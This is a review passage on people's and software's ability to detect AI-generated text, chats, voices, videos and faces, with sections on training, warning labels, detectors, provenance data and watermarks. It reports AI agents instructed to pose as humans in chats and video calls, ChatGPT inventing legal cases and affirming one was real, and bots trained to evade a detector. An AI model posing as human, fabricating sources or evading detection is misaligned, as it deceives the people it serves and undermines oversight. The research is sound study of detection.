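Most readers cannot recognise AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises earlier research, including six experiments in which 4,600 people judged texts that described their supposed authors, with 50% to 52% accuracy. Readers of poetry did slightly worse, at 46.6%, and preferred the rhythm and beauty of the AI poems. Some of this research used models as old as GPT-3 (2020), but there is no obvious reason why the average reader would find newer models' text easier to recognise.

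Some readers do much better. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, annotators who use language models daily for their own writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the words that gave it away. Accuracy also varied widely in the studies Ramos collected. Two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, while 17 readers of medical school applications reached 56%. In a larger study, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of a story as human or AI 66% of the time.

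Skilled readers may be recognising a model's default style. That would help an admissions tutor whose applicants paste in whatever the model produces, but it would help less against a fraudster who tells the model how to write. Experiments with conversational AI suggest that such instructions make a large difference.

### AI agents in text conversations

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, measures whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a three-party version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each judge chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, then picked the human after five minutes. The judge knew that one of the two was a machine, so random guessing would be right half the time.

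*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes tests with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. Judges picked it as the human over the real person in 73% of its games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, was chosen in 56%. Without the persona, the two models were chosen in only 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, was chosen in 23%, so the judges could reject a poor imitation.

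The judges' score of 27% is well below chance, so they did pick up differences between GPT-4.5 and the humans but misread them. They tended to treat typos, gaps in knowledge and a direct, informal manner as signs of a human. The persona gave the model those traits, and the real person may have shown fewer of them. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models seem able to act human but less able to work out for themselves what that requires. A fraudster can give a model instructions for acting human in a one-paragraph prompt.

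Longer conversations helped judges only a little, if at all. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, which might be due to the longer conversations or the change of model. The GPT-4.5 results were published in 2026 but had already appeared in a March 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*.

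Earlier chatbots were easier to identify. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players guessed correctly in 68% of all games and in 60% of games against bots. Their accuracy with human partners must therefore have been above 68%, so they mistook fewer than a third of those partners for bots. This indicates a real ability to tell bots from people.

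Researchers in Finland predicted that language and culture would give people an advantage in recognising AI. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, in which 17 final answers were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The model passed by the standard set in advance, but with 33 definite answers, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%, so the games don't rule out a useful advantage.

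All these players knew they might be talking to a machine. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested people who had not been warned. They put 786 people into online groups of three to do creative, ethical or analytical tasks by text chat. Some groups included one or two AI agents posing as ordinary teammates, some supportive and others argumentative. The researchers waited until afterwards to ask participants whether each teammate was a human or an AI.

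Participants identified 31.7% of the AI agents and wrongly flagged 27.6% of the humans. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.117, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.257. This interval includes zero, which is chance performance, just as the wide intervals in the review by Diel and colleagues include 50%, but it is narrow enough to be informative. Even at its upper end, someone comparing one AI teammate with one human teammate would pick out the AI only about 57% of the time. Participants rated the AI agents as seeming slightly less human than the humans (5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale), so they may have sensed a difference without being able to use it to identify the AI agents.

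Yan and colleagues also argue that not even a minority of participants was good at the task. Their data cannot support this, because each person judged only two teammates, far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

Yan and colleagues built a statistical model to identify AI teammates from features of the conversations, such as vocabulary, tone and the use of small words like "the" and "of". Its AUROC was 0.983, meaning it would rank a random AI teammate as more likely to be AI than a random human teammate about 98% of the time. In groups with one AI agent and two humans, it identified the agent in 95.3% of cases. A chatty, conversational style was one of the strongest signs of an AI agent, but participants took it as a sign of a human. They also suspected that teammates who replied quickly were AI, although speed was not a reliable sign in the mixed groups.

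Unlike the participants, the statistical model had learned from labelled conversations with agents of the same design, although Yan and colleagues tested it on groups it had not seen. General-purpose language models without such training do less well. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was given pairs of dialogues and picked the one between two humans 77.9% of the time. Yan and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that the participants missed usable evidence, but it doesn't show that an outside service could detect any AI agent in a chat.

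Shared experience may help people recognize AI more than writing style does. Jones and Bergen's undergraduates did slightly better than the people recruited online, possibly because they could ask each other about their campus. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle school students played a chat game against AI doubles of themselves and their classmates. As the students improved with practice, they relied less on how a message was written and more on what they knew about one another. Yet even close friends and relatives failed to identify an AI imitation of a person 44% of the time in an experiment cited by Schumacher and colleagues.

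### AI agents that speak or appear on video

People are better at telling an AI agent from a person when the agent has a voice. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges correctly classified 83.6% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine and 70.3% of those between two people (d′ of about 1.5). Their overall accuracy was 72.8%, including a third set of "pseudo human" dialogues that they found harder.

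People seem to detect AI best in live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) arranged video calls of ten minutes or more between 200 people and AI agents. Each agent combined a language model with a synthetic voice and a stock on-screen face, and was instructed to pose as human. The participants did not know they would meet an AI. In a questionnaire after the call, 80.5% said they had realised within ten seconds, another 13% said within thirty, and 1% said they had never realised.

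They gave specific, believable reasons, including unnatural movements, odd facial expressions, flat or robotic speech, and mouths out of step with the words. The agents also took 3.79 seconds on average to reply, while the usual gap in English conversation is about a quarter of a second. Most people would probably notice at least some of these flaws.

The 80.5% figure is less reliable. Barrington and colleagues told participants they had been talking to an AI, then asked how long it had taken them to realise. Once told, people may remember a vague unease as a firm conclusion, or not want to admit they were fooled. One participant who ticked "over five minutes" wrote that the mouth and face had given the agent away from the beginning. The experiment also had no human callers, so it has no false-alarm rate. Some participants might have become equally suspicious of a real stranger with a poor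 connection.

These doubts are more about the size of the effect than whether it exists. The experiment is good evidence that people could recognise many of the live video agents available in early 2026, including some that ran on small, cheap models. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because the agents used stock faces and did not imitate anyone the participants knew. A criminal speaking through a face-swapping tool would also reply at normal speed, which would remove one of the clues. Barrington and colleagues expect the agents to improve quickly and describe their collection as a benchmark for its time.

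### Results by medium

The table separates situations where people seem to guess from those where they have some ability to tell AI from real. "Untested" means none of the experiments above covers the situation.

| What people have to judge | Result | Where people stand |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2-type faces with obvious flaws removed | Slightly better than chance (Gilbert) | Close to chance |
| Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85.2% correct (*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*) | Well above chance |
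| ChatGPT images of celebrities | Not distinguishable from photographs (*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*) | At chance |
| Silent video of everyday scenes | 62.5% correct, d′ 0.66 (Xue and colleagues) | Above chance, but weak |
| Video made from a text description | 43% caught, 36% false alarms (Sarfraz and colleagues) | Close to chance |
| Voices from commercial services | 61.3% caught, 35.9% false alarms (Müller and Choong) | Above chance, but weak |
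| Openings of scam calls | d′ near zero, 22 listeners (Bhatti and colleagues) | Apparently at chance, but a very small test |
| Short texts about the author | 50% to 52% correct (*Is This Book AI-Generated?*) | At chance, though some frequent AI users do well with other texts |
| Text chat with GPT-4.5 playing a persona, judge warned | Real person chosen in 27% of games (Jones and Bergen) | Below chance |
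| AI teammates in text chat, no warning | d′ 0.117 (Yan and colleagues) | At or very near chance |
| Spoken dialogues with AI systems | 72.8% correct (*Human or Machine?*) | Above chance |
| Live video call with a stock AI agent | 80.5% said they knew within ten seconds (Barrington and colleagues) | Probably well above chance, but no false-alarm rate |
| Live phone call in the cloned voice of a relative | None | Untested |
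| Live video call with a fake of a colleague | None | Untested |

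## Training, warnings and outside checks

Leaving users to spot fakes would be cheap, and arguably fair, if a short course or a warning label made their judgment reliable. Training has worked well in the laboratory for one kind of AI-generated face, but it barely helped hospital staff avoid phishing emails. Labels weaken a fake's influence, though many people still rely on a video after reading that it is fake.

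### Training people to spot AI faces

The most encouraging result comes from Amy Dawel's team. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, PNAS, June 2026) argues that teaching people to look for particular flaws has largely failed. The team instead trained people to judge their overall impression of a face. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive. Untrained people notice these qualities but often misread them, for example by taking an odd-looking face for AI.

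Dawel, Mah and colleagues describe the method in *People can learn to spot AI faces*. Forty-five people rated about 100 faces on the six qualities. The researchers told them which faces were AI but not how the qualities differed, so they had to work that out themselves. In one test, participants had to pick the one AI face from three new faces. Average accuracy rose from 40% before the training to 80% afterwards, where guessing would give 33%. All 45 people improved, and several came close to 100%.

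Exactly one of the three faces was always AI, so people could not have raised their scores just by becoming more suspicious. The scores correspond to a rise in sensitivity (d′) from about 0.2 to about 1.7. A control study ruled out practice as the explanation, a Canadian team got equally strong results, and the training worked just as well online.

All the faces came from one generator, StyleGAN3, and nobody yet knows whether the skill transfers to faces from other generators. It may not, because diffusion models may make more varied and distinctive faces, which would weaken the clues that people learned. The researchers also don't know how long the benefit lasts or whether the training works for older adults.

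Even a d′ of 1.7 leaves many false alarms. A person with that sensitivity and no bias toward calling faces real or fake would catch about 80% of fake faces and wrongly flag about 20% of real ones. On a dating site where one profile picture in ten was fake, only about 30% of the pictures that person flagged would be fake.

A shorter course, *DISCERN-AI*, also seems to work. Developed at the University of Southampton, it takes 15 to 20 minutes. It teaches people that well-proportioned, familiar-looking faces and polished images suggest AI, that memorable faces suggest a real person, and that smooth skin and smiles don't indicate either. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people, who did worse than chance without the training and better than chance after it. A shortened version still helped 20 days later. The AI faces came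 from StyleGAN2, an even older generator. According to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026), computer models using the same cues reached 94% accuracy, higher than the trainees did.

Pointing out flaws helped much less in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, which also used StyleGAN3. Volunteers spent about five minutes looking at examples of faults, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and judging a few practice faces. Trained people of ordinary ability caught 51% of the AI faces, compared with 31% in an untrained group. But training only raised their d′, a score that also accounts for false alarms, from worse than guessing (−0.49) to about the level of guessing (−0.07). Only the trained super-recognisers ended above chance, with a d′ of 0.74.

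Dawel's participants had a longer session and many more labelled faces, so the different results don't prove that overall impressions are better clues than flaws. Training on flaws can also work when it is more thorough. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute talk with 57 example images, most of them from diffusion models. The tests included full-body and group shots as well as portraits. Accuracy rose 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because the analysts recognised more of the real images. In an earlier experiment they describe, training had improved detection of AI faces by nearly 20 points but made people 5 points worse at recognising real ones.

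The analysts' gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 15 points. Everyone judged 40 images before the talk and 40 after it, so practice might explain part of the improvement.

Dawel thinks people should stay involved in detection even though software exists. In an Australian National University report, she objects that detection algorithms are opaque and have serious weaknesses, and calls for methods that are "ethical and explainable". Dawel, Mah and colleagues add that converting an image from one file type to another is enough to fool some detectors. These weaknesses are a better argument for keeping people involved than opacity is, because a trained person who relies on a rapid impression of a face may not be able to explain the verdict either.

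Her case is strongest for people who examine images for work and can use software to help. It is weaker for the general public, who would need training for each new kind of fake. Dawel herself was more cautious a few months earlier, when she told Gilbert that recognising the limits of our own judgment would become increasingly important.

### Training people who are busy with something else

Unlike laboratory volunteers, who have agreed to spend time on training, employees may close the page. In a 2025 paper, *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month trial in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, received simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page, except for a control group, who saw only an error message.

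Employees in the training groups clicked on later emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a fake notice about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy, and a criminal can choose to send the second kind. Annual security training, which every employee had to take, did not help either. People who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who had last done so more than a year before.

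The result was poor partly because people hardly looked at the training. Employees ended more than half the sessions within ten seconds and completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

The trial did not record whether trained staff also ignored more genuine emails, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. It also tested ordinary phishing rather than AI fakes. But it is much closer to everyday life than the face experiments, and it suggests that a course that doubles accuracy among volunteers could do very little for a workforce, let alone a bank's customers.

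### Warnings and labels

When a specific item is labeled, someone else has already determined whether it is AI-generated, and the user only has to act on the label. Laws that require labels on AI content depend on people doing this.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake in which a fictional local official seems to admit taking a bribe. Of the people who watched it without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty because of the video. Of those who first read that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did. In a control group, who saw a version with the admission drowned out by noise, 10.4% did.

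Some of these viewers may not have believed the warning, but that doesn't fully explain the result. In a separate experiment with the same deepfake, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Carter was a character in a story, and Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule out that viewers treated his confession as part of the plot.

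*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video in which a witness named a politician as the driver. A warning made viewers less sure of the politician's guilt, but they still suspected him more than people who had never seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

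Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. If they discount the witness, they have no one else who could have driven the car, so they continue to believe it was the only suspect. If so, a label might work better with an account of what really happened. The warning's wording may also have mattered, because "likely to be false" leaves some room for believing the content.

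Participants in these experiments were asked for their opinions about a stranger, not for money. Someone who read "this is a deepfake" above an investment advert might well close it, but we can't tell from these results how many people would. The warnings were also unusually prominent. In the experiments by Spearing and colleagues, the warning filled the screen for at least five seconds, while a label on social media is easy to miss.

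Labels can also mislead people. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) summarises research in which labels reduced belief in true claims that used AI-generated material and increased belief in misleading AI items that had no label. Both effects make sense if people read "AI-generated" as "false" and no label as "checked". *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) likewise found that people saw labelled content as less accurate, but that labels had limited effects otherwise. Even so, participants in the user study in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) said they would like labels on all AI-generated content on social media.

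### The cost of disbelieving genuine material

The easiest warning to give is a general one that deepfakes exist, without identifying which videos are fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this too. It made no clear difference to whether people thought the video they watched was a deepfake, but it made them less willing to believe its content. On a scale from −3 to 3, ratings of Carter's guilt fell from 2.14 to 0.73 for the deepfake and from 2.18 to 1.49 for a real recording of an actor reading the same script. The drop was larger for the deepfake, but the experiment was too small to show that the warning affected the two videos differently. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding such warnings altogether.

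General suspicion helps people catch fakes, but it also makes them disbelieve more real things. The volunteers who watched the DF26 videos had a d′ of 0.77. To catch 80% of the fakes just by being more suspicious, they would have had to disbelieve about 53% of the real clips as well. Since most of what people see and hear is genuine, nearly all of their extra mistakes would be about genuine things.

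Some of those mistakes do serious harm. A customer who hangs up on a real call from the bank's fraud team may lose the chance to stop a theft, and a parent may ignore a child who has really had an accident. Distrust also helps people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the real video of Carter as a deepfake, the share of viewers who judged him guilty because of the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%.

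### Judging together

People who cannot tell AI from real on their own might do better by asking others, depending on how accurate each person is and whether they make the same mistakes. In one experiment with super-recognisers and people of ordinary ability, untrained participants in the ordinary group picked the AI face out of a pair only 42% of the time. Voting can lower accuracy when each person is wrong more often than right. If eleven such people voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be right only about 29% of the time.

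Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI start with an advantage. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* analysed 285 posts in which the submitter knew whether an item was real and challenged the others to guess. The group's overall opinion after 12 hours was right 72.3% of the time. It identified 80% of the AI items but also called 33% of the real ones AI, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

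Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. Eleven independent judges of that quality would reach about 87% by majority vote, so the forum gained less from combining its members' judgments than it could have. Its members probably made many of the same mistakes, especially calling real items AI. During the year, the odds that the group would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month, while its detection of AI items seems to have improved at a similar rate. The two changes roughly cancelled out, as one would expect if members were becoming more suspicious but no more skilful.

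The forum may be most useful for finding someone who looks up the source. Only 3.9% of the individual comments that gave reasons mentioned a check such as a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the forum's automatic discussion summaries did. The comparison is imperfect because most of the summaries came from posts where the submitter did not know the answer and looking it up did not spoil a game. Still, one person who finds the original photograph can settle a question that many people would otherwise argue about. However, a forum that takes 12 hours to answer cannot help someone during a phone call.

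### Checking by another route

Unlike everything above, a source check does not depend on how convincing the fake is. Even when a cloned voice sounds exactly like their daughter, a parent can find out where she is by hanging up and dialing her saved number, rather than judging the call by how it sounds.

The check has to use a route that the fraudster doesn't control. Mrs K put her doubts to the scammer, and Dawn asked for a call from the same number that had sent the messages. Sharon Brightwell saw her daughter's number on the screen. A faked caller ID affects only the incoming call, so she would normally have reached her real daughter by dialling the number herself. The chairman of Fideuram got a call from a lawyer that seemed to confirm the chief executive's message independently, but the thieves had arranged both.

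Calling back does not always work. The daughter may not answer, and the fraudster will usually give the victim a reason not to hang up. There may also be nobody to call. Mrs K could not telephone the entrepreneur in the advert, though she could have looked for the investment firm in the financial regulator's register.

A general web search is less dependable than a register. Kamali and colleagues cite research in which people who searched online to check misinformation sometimes came to believe it more. Search results can include pages that repeat the false claim, so the person must still judge which material looks trustworthy.

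Sometimes the best way to check an image is to inspect the thing it shows. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. Kamali and colleagues cite this as an example of the harm one misjudged image can do. But stopping the trains was arguably the right decision, since a few late services are far less harmful than a train on a broken bridge. Network Rail needed to know whether the bridge was safe, and its engineers could find that out without determining whether the image was real.

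### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have had to decide who is responsible when a lawyer relies on an AI system that makes up legal cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief that cited decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. Like Mrs K, he had checked with the source that was in doubt. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the other side could not find them. He saw nothing wrong with using AI for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

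The High Court in London took a similar view in 2025 in *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. A solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his professional regulator.

It is reasonable to leave lawyers responsible for checking their citations. An invented case can have a plausible name, court and date, but a legal database will show within minutes whether it exists. Lawyers have access to a database, are paid to use it and have no fraudster pressing them for an answer. Just as important, they can look up every citation in a brief, whether or not it seems suspicious. A parent cannot call back after every telephone call, and so has to notice that something is wrong before calling back can help.

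Looking up a case shows only that it exists. The lawyer still has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument, which takes longer but is part of the job. The requirement to check cases is harder on people who represent themselves in court, because they may not know that a chatbot can invent a case or where to look one up.

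## What platforms, banks and developers can catch

Moving the job of checking away from users helps only if someone else can do it better. Platforms and developers have software that tries to recognise a fake from its content or looks for a mark the generator left in it. Platforms, banks and telephone companies can also ignore the content and check who paid for an advert, where a call came from or whether a payment is unusual for the customer.

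### Detection software

Engineers train a detector on large collections of items labelled real or fake. It then scores each new item, and whoever runs it chooses the score above which an item counts as fake. A platform can run a detector on every upload, but a bank never sees the advert that persuaded its customer, and a telephone company would have to listen to its customers' calls to use one.

Detectors often fail on fakes that differ from their training examples. Shykula and colleagues ran nine published detectors on DF26, their 2026 collection of fake public speakers. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. One had an AUROC (the chance of scoring a random fake above a random real clip) of 94.3% on CelebDF++, which also consists of manipulated faces, but only 49.8% on DF26, no better than guessing. The best of the nine reached 69.7% on DF26, about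 the same as the student volunteers, whose d′ of 0.77 corresponds to an AUROC of about 71%.

The detectors and the students had trouble with different clips. The students did best on the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but a detector called Effort had an AUROC of 13.6% on them, far below guessing, because it usually scored them as more authentic than real footage. The students could not tell LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips from real ones, but three detectors reached about 80% to 84% on them.

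Old training data explains much of the failure. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector, GenD-PE, on DF26's official statements and matching fakes from one open-source generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, then tested it on other kinds of scenes. Its AUROC rose from 66.5% to 96.8% for Grok Imagine, from 76.6% to 95.6% for Veo 3.1 and from 88.3% to 93.1% for Wan 2.6, although the new training data contained no clips from these generators. It did not improve on Kling 3.0, and its AUROC on LTX 2.3's image-to-video clips fell from 86.5% to 67.0%. When they retrained it on LTX 2.3 instead, its average across all the generators dropped slightly. A platform would therefore have to test every update against many generators before relying on it.

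A large platform's own detector may be much better than these nine because the platform can keep collecting new fakes and retraining on them. Outsiders can't easily check this. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, but *Drowning in AI Slop*, an audit of how four platforms label AI content, found no published details of how it works.

### A million genuine clips

False alarms matter more to a platform than to a single viewer, because the platform checks everything. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of real videos like those in its training data. On the real political clips, five ordinary published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1%, and four versions of detectors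 designed to withstand tampering flagged 10.7% to 37.0%.

Out of a million genuine clips, the ordinary detectors would wrongly flag between 106,000 and 151,000, and the worst of the others would flag 370,000. At one minute per clip, a moderator would need about 1,770 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to check even 106,000.

False alarms would affect some sources much more than others. One ordinary detector flagged 4.1% of the protest clips but 23.4% of those from the US State Department. A platform that buys a detector with a promised false-alarm rate of 5% needs to measure that rate again on its own material.

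Cakiroglu and colleagues also built a detector, Tau-Anchor, which flagged 6.4% of the real clips. With the threshold reset to give exactly 5% false alarms on these clips, it caught 77.9% of the fakes, while the best ordinary detector caught 36.4%. But if only one clip in 1,000 were fake, a million genuine clips would come with about 1,000 fakes. Tau-Anchor would catch about 780 of them and wrongly flag 50,000 genuine clips, so only about 1.5% of its flags would be right. This performance may not carry over to other material, as Tau-Anchor's AUROC was 94.1% on CivicBench but 71.5% on official statements from DF26.

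These figures rule out deleting everything a detector flags, but platforms can respond more mildly. YouTube lets creators remove a label that its internal system has applied, but not one based on a more reliable signal. Detectors may also be more useful for adverts like the one Mrs K saw, because fakes are more common among them than among ordinary posts. Holding such an advert back for a human check does little harm if it is genuine.

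### People and machines compared

Whether people or machines detect fakes better depends heavily on the test. The table gives the share of correct answers in three comparisons. A "group" result combines the answers of several people or several detectors.

| Test | People | Detectors | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 faces (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 49% | 97% and 79% | Not tested |
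| Face-swap videos from 2020 (Pehlivanoglu and colleagues) | 63% | 49% and 39% | Not tested |
| YouTube-style videos, average individual (Postiglione and colleagues) | 74.3% | 61.0% | Not tested |
| The same videos, group | 89.0% | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Home videos from mobile phones, average individual | 78.4% | 53.7% | Not tested |
| The same videos, group | 92.8% | 60.7% | 92.4% |
| Social media bots, group (La Gatta and colleagues) | 64.5% | 77.7% after tuning | 79.5% |

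Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that machines were better than people at telling real from fake in still images of faces, but worse with video. The better video detector could not tell the two apart, as it flagged 83% of the deepfakes and 86% of the real videos. The choice of detectors may explain the difference between images and video more than the medium does. The researchers chose face detectors that already worked well on images from this family of generators, whereas the video detectors had never trained on the collection used in the test. Both the detectors and the fakes were also several years old.

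*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) describes a much larger comparison. An American judge had asked the researchers for a deepfake of himself chopping wood, and detectors failed to recognise it, perhaps because the camera moved and his face was often small or partly hidden. The researchers then tested 200 people and 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos. One set came from DF40, a standard collection of mostly well-framed faces. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a cupboard, and the researchers swapped their faces.

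The average person beat the average detector on both the standard videos and the home videos. A platform would not pick an average detector, though, and many of the 95 detectors had trained only on older collections. On the standard videos, the detectors as a group came close to the people as a group. The home videos are a more serious problem, because nearly all the detectors were close to guessing on them, and combining the detectors raised accuracy only to 60.7%.

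People mostly erred by accepting fakes, and detectors by flagging real videos, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Postiglione and colleagues gave more accurate judges more weight, then averaged the people's and detectors' verdicts equally. This raised accuracy on the standard videos to 94.1%. On the home videos, adding the detectors did not make the group of people more accurate, but it removed the group's few confident mistakes. Each video had about six human ratings on average. A platform could collect that many for a disputed video or a suspicious advert, but hardly for every upload.

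Accounts run by AI pose a slightly different problem because the evidence is in their behaviour over time. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied a five-day experiment on a small social network with 225 accounts for human participants and 80 for bots. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread a message while evading an automatic detector. Participants reported accounts they suspected, and their combined reports were right 64.5% of the time. Detectors trained on older bots scored between 38.5% and 55.8%. One that called every account a bot scored 51.3%, so about half the accounts behind these scores must have been bots, a much higher share than in the whole network.

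After the researchers retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment, the best combination reached 77.7%, and adding human reports raised this to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from the retraining, which requires a platform to have already identified some of the bots in a campaign. The number of reports was still informative: 47% of the accounts that participants reported once were bots, compared with 86% of those reported four times, though there were only seven in the latter group. Only the platform can add up reports in this way. But nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of those were bots, so a platform that waits for reports will miss many bots.

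### Provenance data from creation to display

A camera or generator can make detection unnecessary by recording how it made a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, develops the main standard for this provenance data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the standard works and where the data gets lost.

1. The camera, editing program or AI generator writes a "manifest", a set of statements about where the file came from, how it has changed and whether AI was involved. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do this. OpenAI has added such data to images from DALL·E 3, according to *AI Identity* (2026).

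2. The tool ties the manifest to the file cryptographically and signs it with a digital certificate. Software can later check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

3. Editing programs that support the standard add their own changes to the record. Other programs may drop it.

4. Someone uploads the file. Platforms usually compress uploads again, and most of them strip out the manifest in the process. A screenshot also leaves it behind.

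5. If the manifest survives, the platform reads it and decides what to show. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) followed one AI image with a valid manifest onto four platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn automatically displayed a small "Cr" icon that users could select for details. On Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the examples show an AI label appearing after the person who posted the image had chosen to add one.

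Most genuine files have no manifest, so a missing one is no evidence that a file is fake. A valid manifest records a file's history but doesn't show that what it depicts is true, a distinction that *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) makes. For example, a real photograph of a flood can have a valid manifest and still mislead people if someone posts it as a picture of a different flood.

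### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it doesn't depend on separate data attached to the file. The generator's owner makes pixel changes too small to see, and matching software later looks for the pattern. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, which had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. At that time, only selected testers could use the service that reads the marks. By September 2026, anyone could check an image through Google's Gemini, and *Drowning in AI Slop* reports finding SynthID marks in files from OpenAI and Runway as well.

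Watermarks survive uploading better than manifests do. When the auditors downloaded their test files from the platforms, most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their own watermarks. A platform that uses those tools could therefore label content even after another platform had removed the manifest.

Neither method helps when a generator leaves no mark. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that commercial services mark their videos and refuse many requests for videos of real politicians, but anyone can download open models and run them on a single consumer graphics card. Platforms have to rely on detectors to catch videos made with these models.

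### How often platforms show a label

In October 2025 the news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169 (33%). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items and again found inconsistent results. IPTC, a standards body for news media, points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised.

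A newer test in *Drowning in AI Slop* had better results. On 21 September 2026 the auditors uploaded photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, made with ten popular AI tools. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. All but two of the 17 files contained machine-readable signals, so most of the uploads that went unlabelled had a signal the platform could have detected. Every platform labelled the files from Gemini, but TikTok and YouTube missed those from OpenAI. YouTube had recognised all of OpenAI's content in March, so a platform that recognises a tool's output now may miss it later.

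Platforms did worse at labelling deepfakes that other people had posted. The auditors searched for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, examined 400 of the posts they found and identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a platform label. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 48%. People who post deceptive videos may remove the signals or use tools that never added any, whereas the auditors uploaded their own test files untouched. The auditors counted only fakes they could recognise, and more convincing ones may be labelled more or less often.

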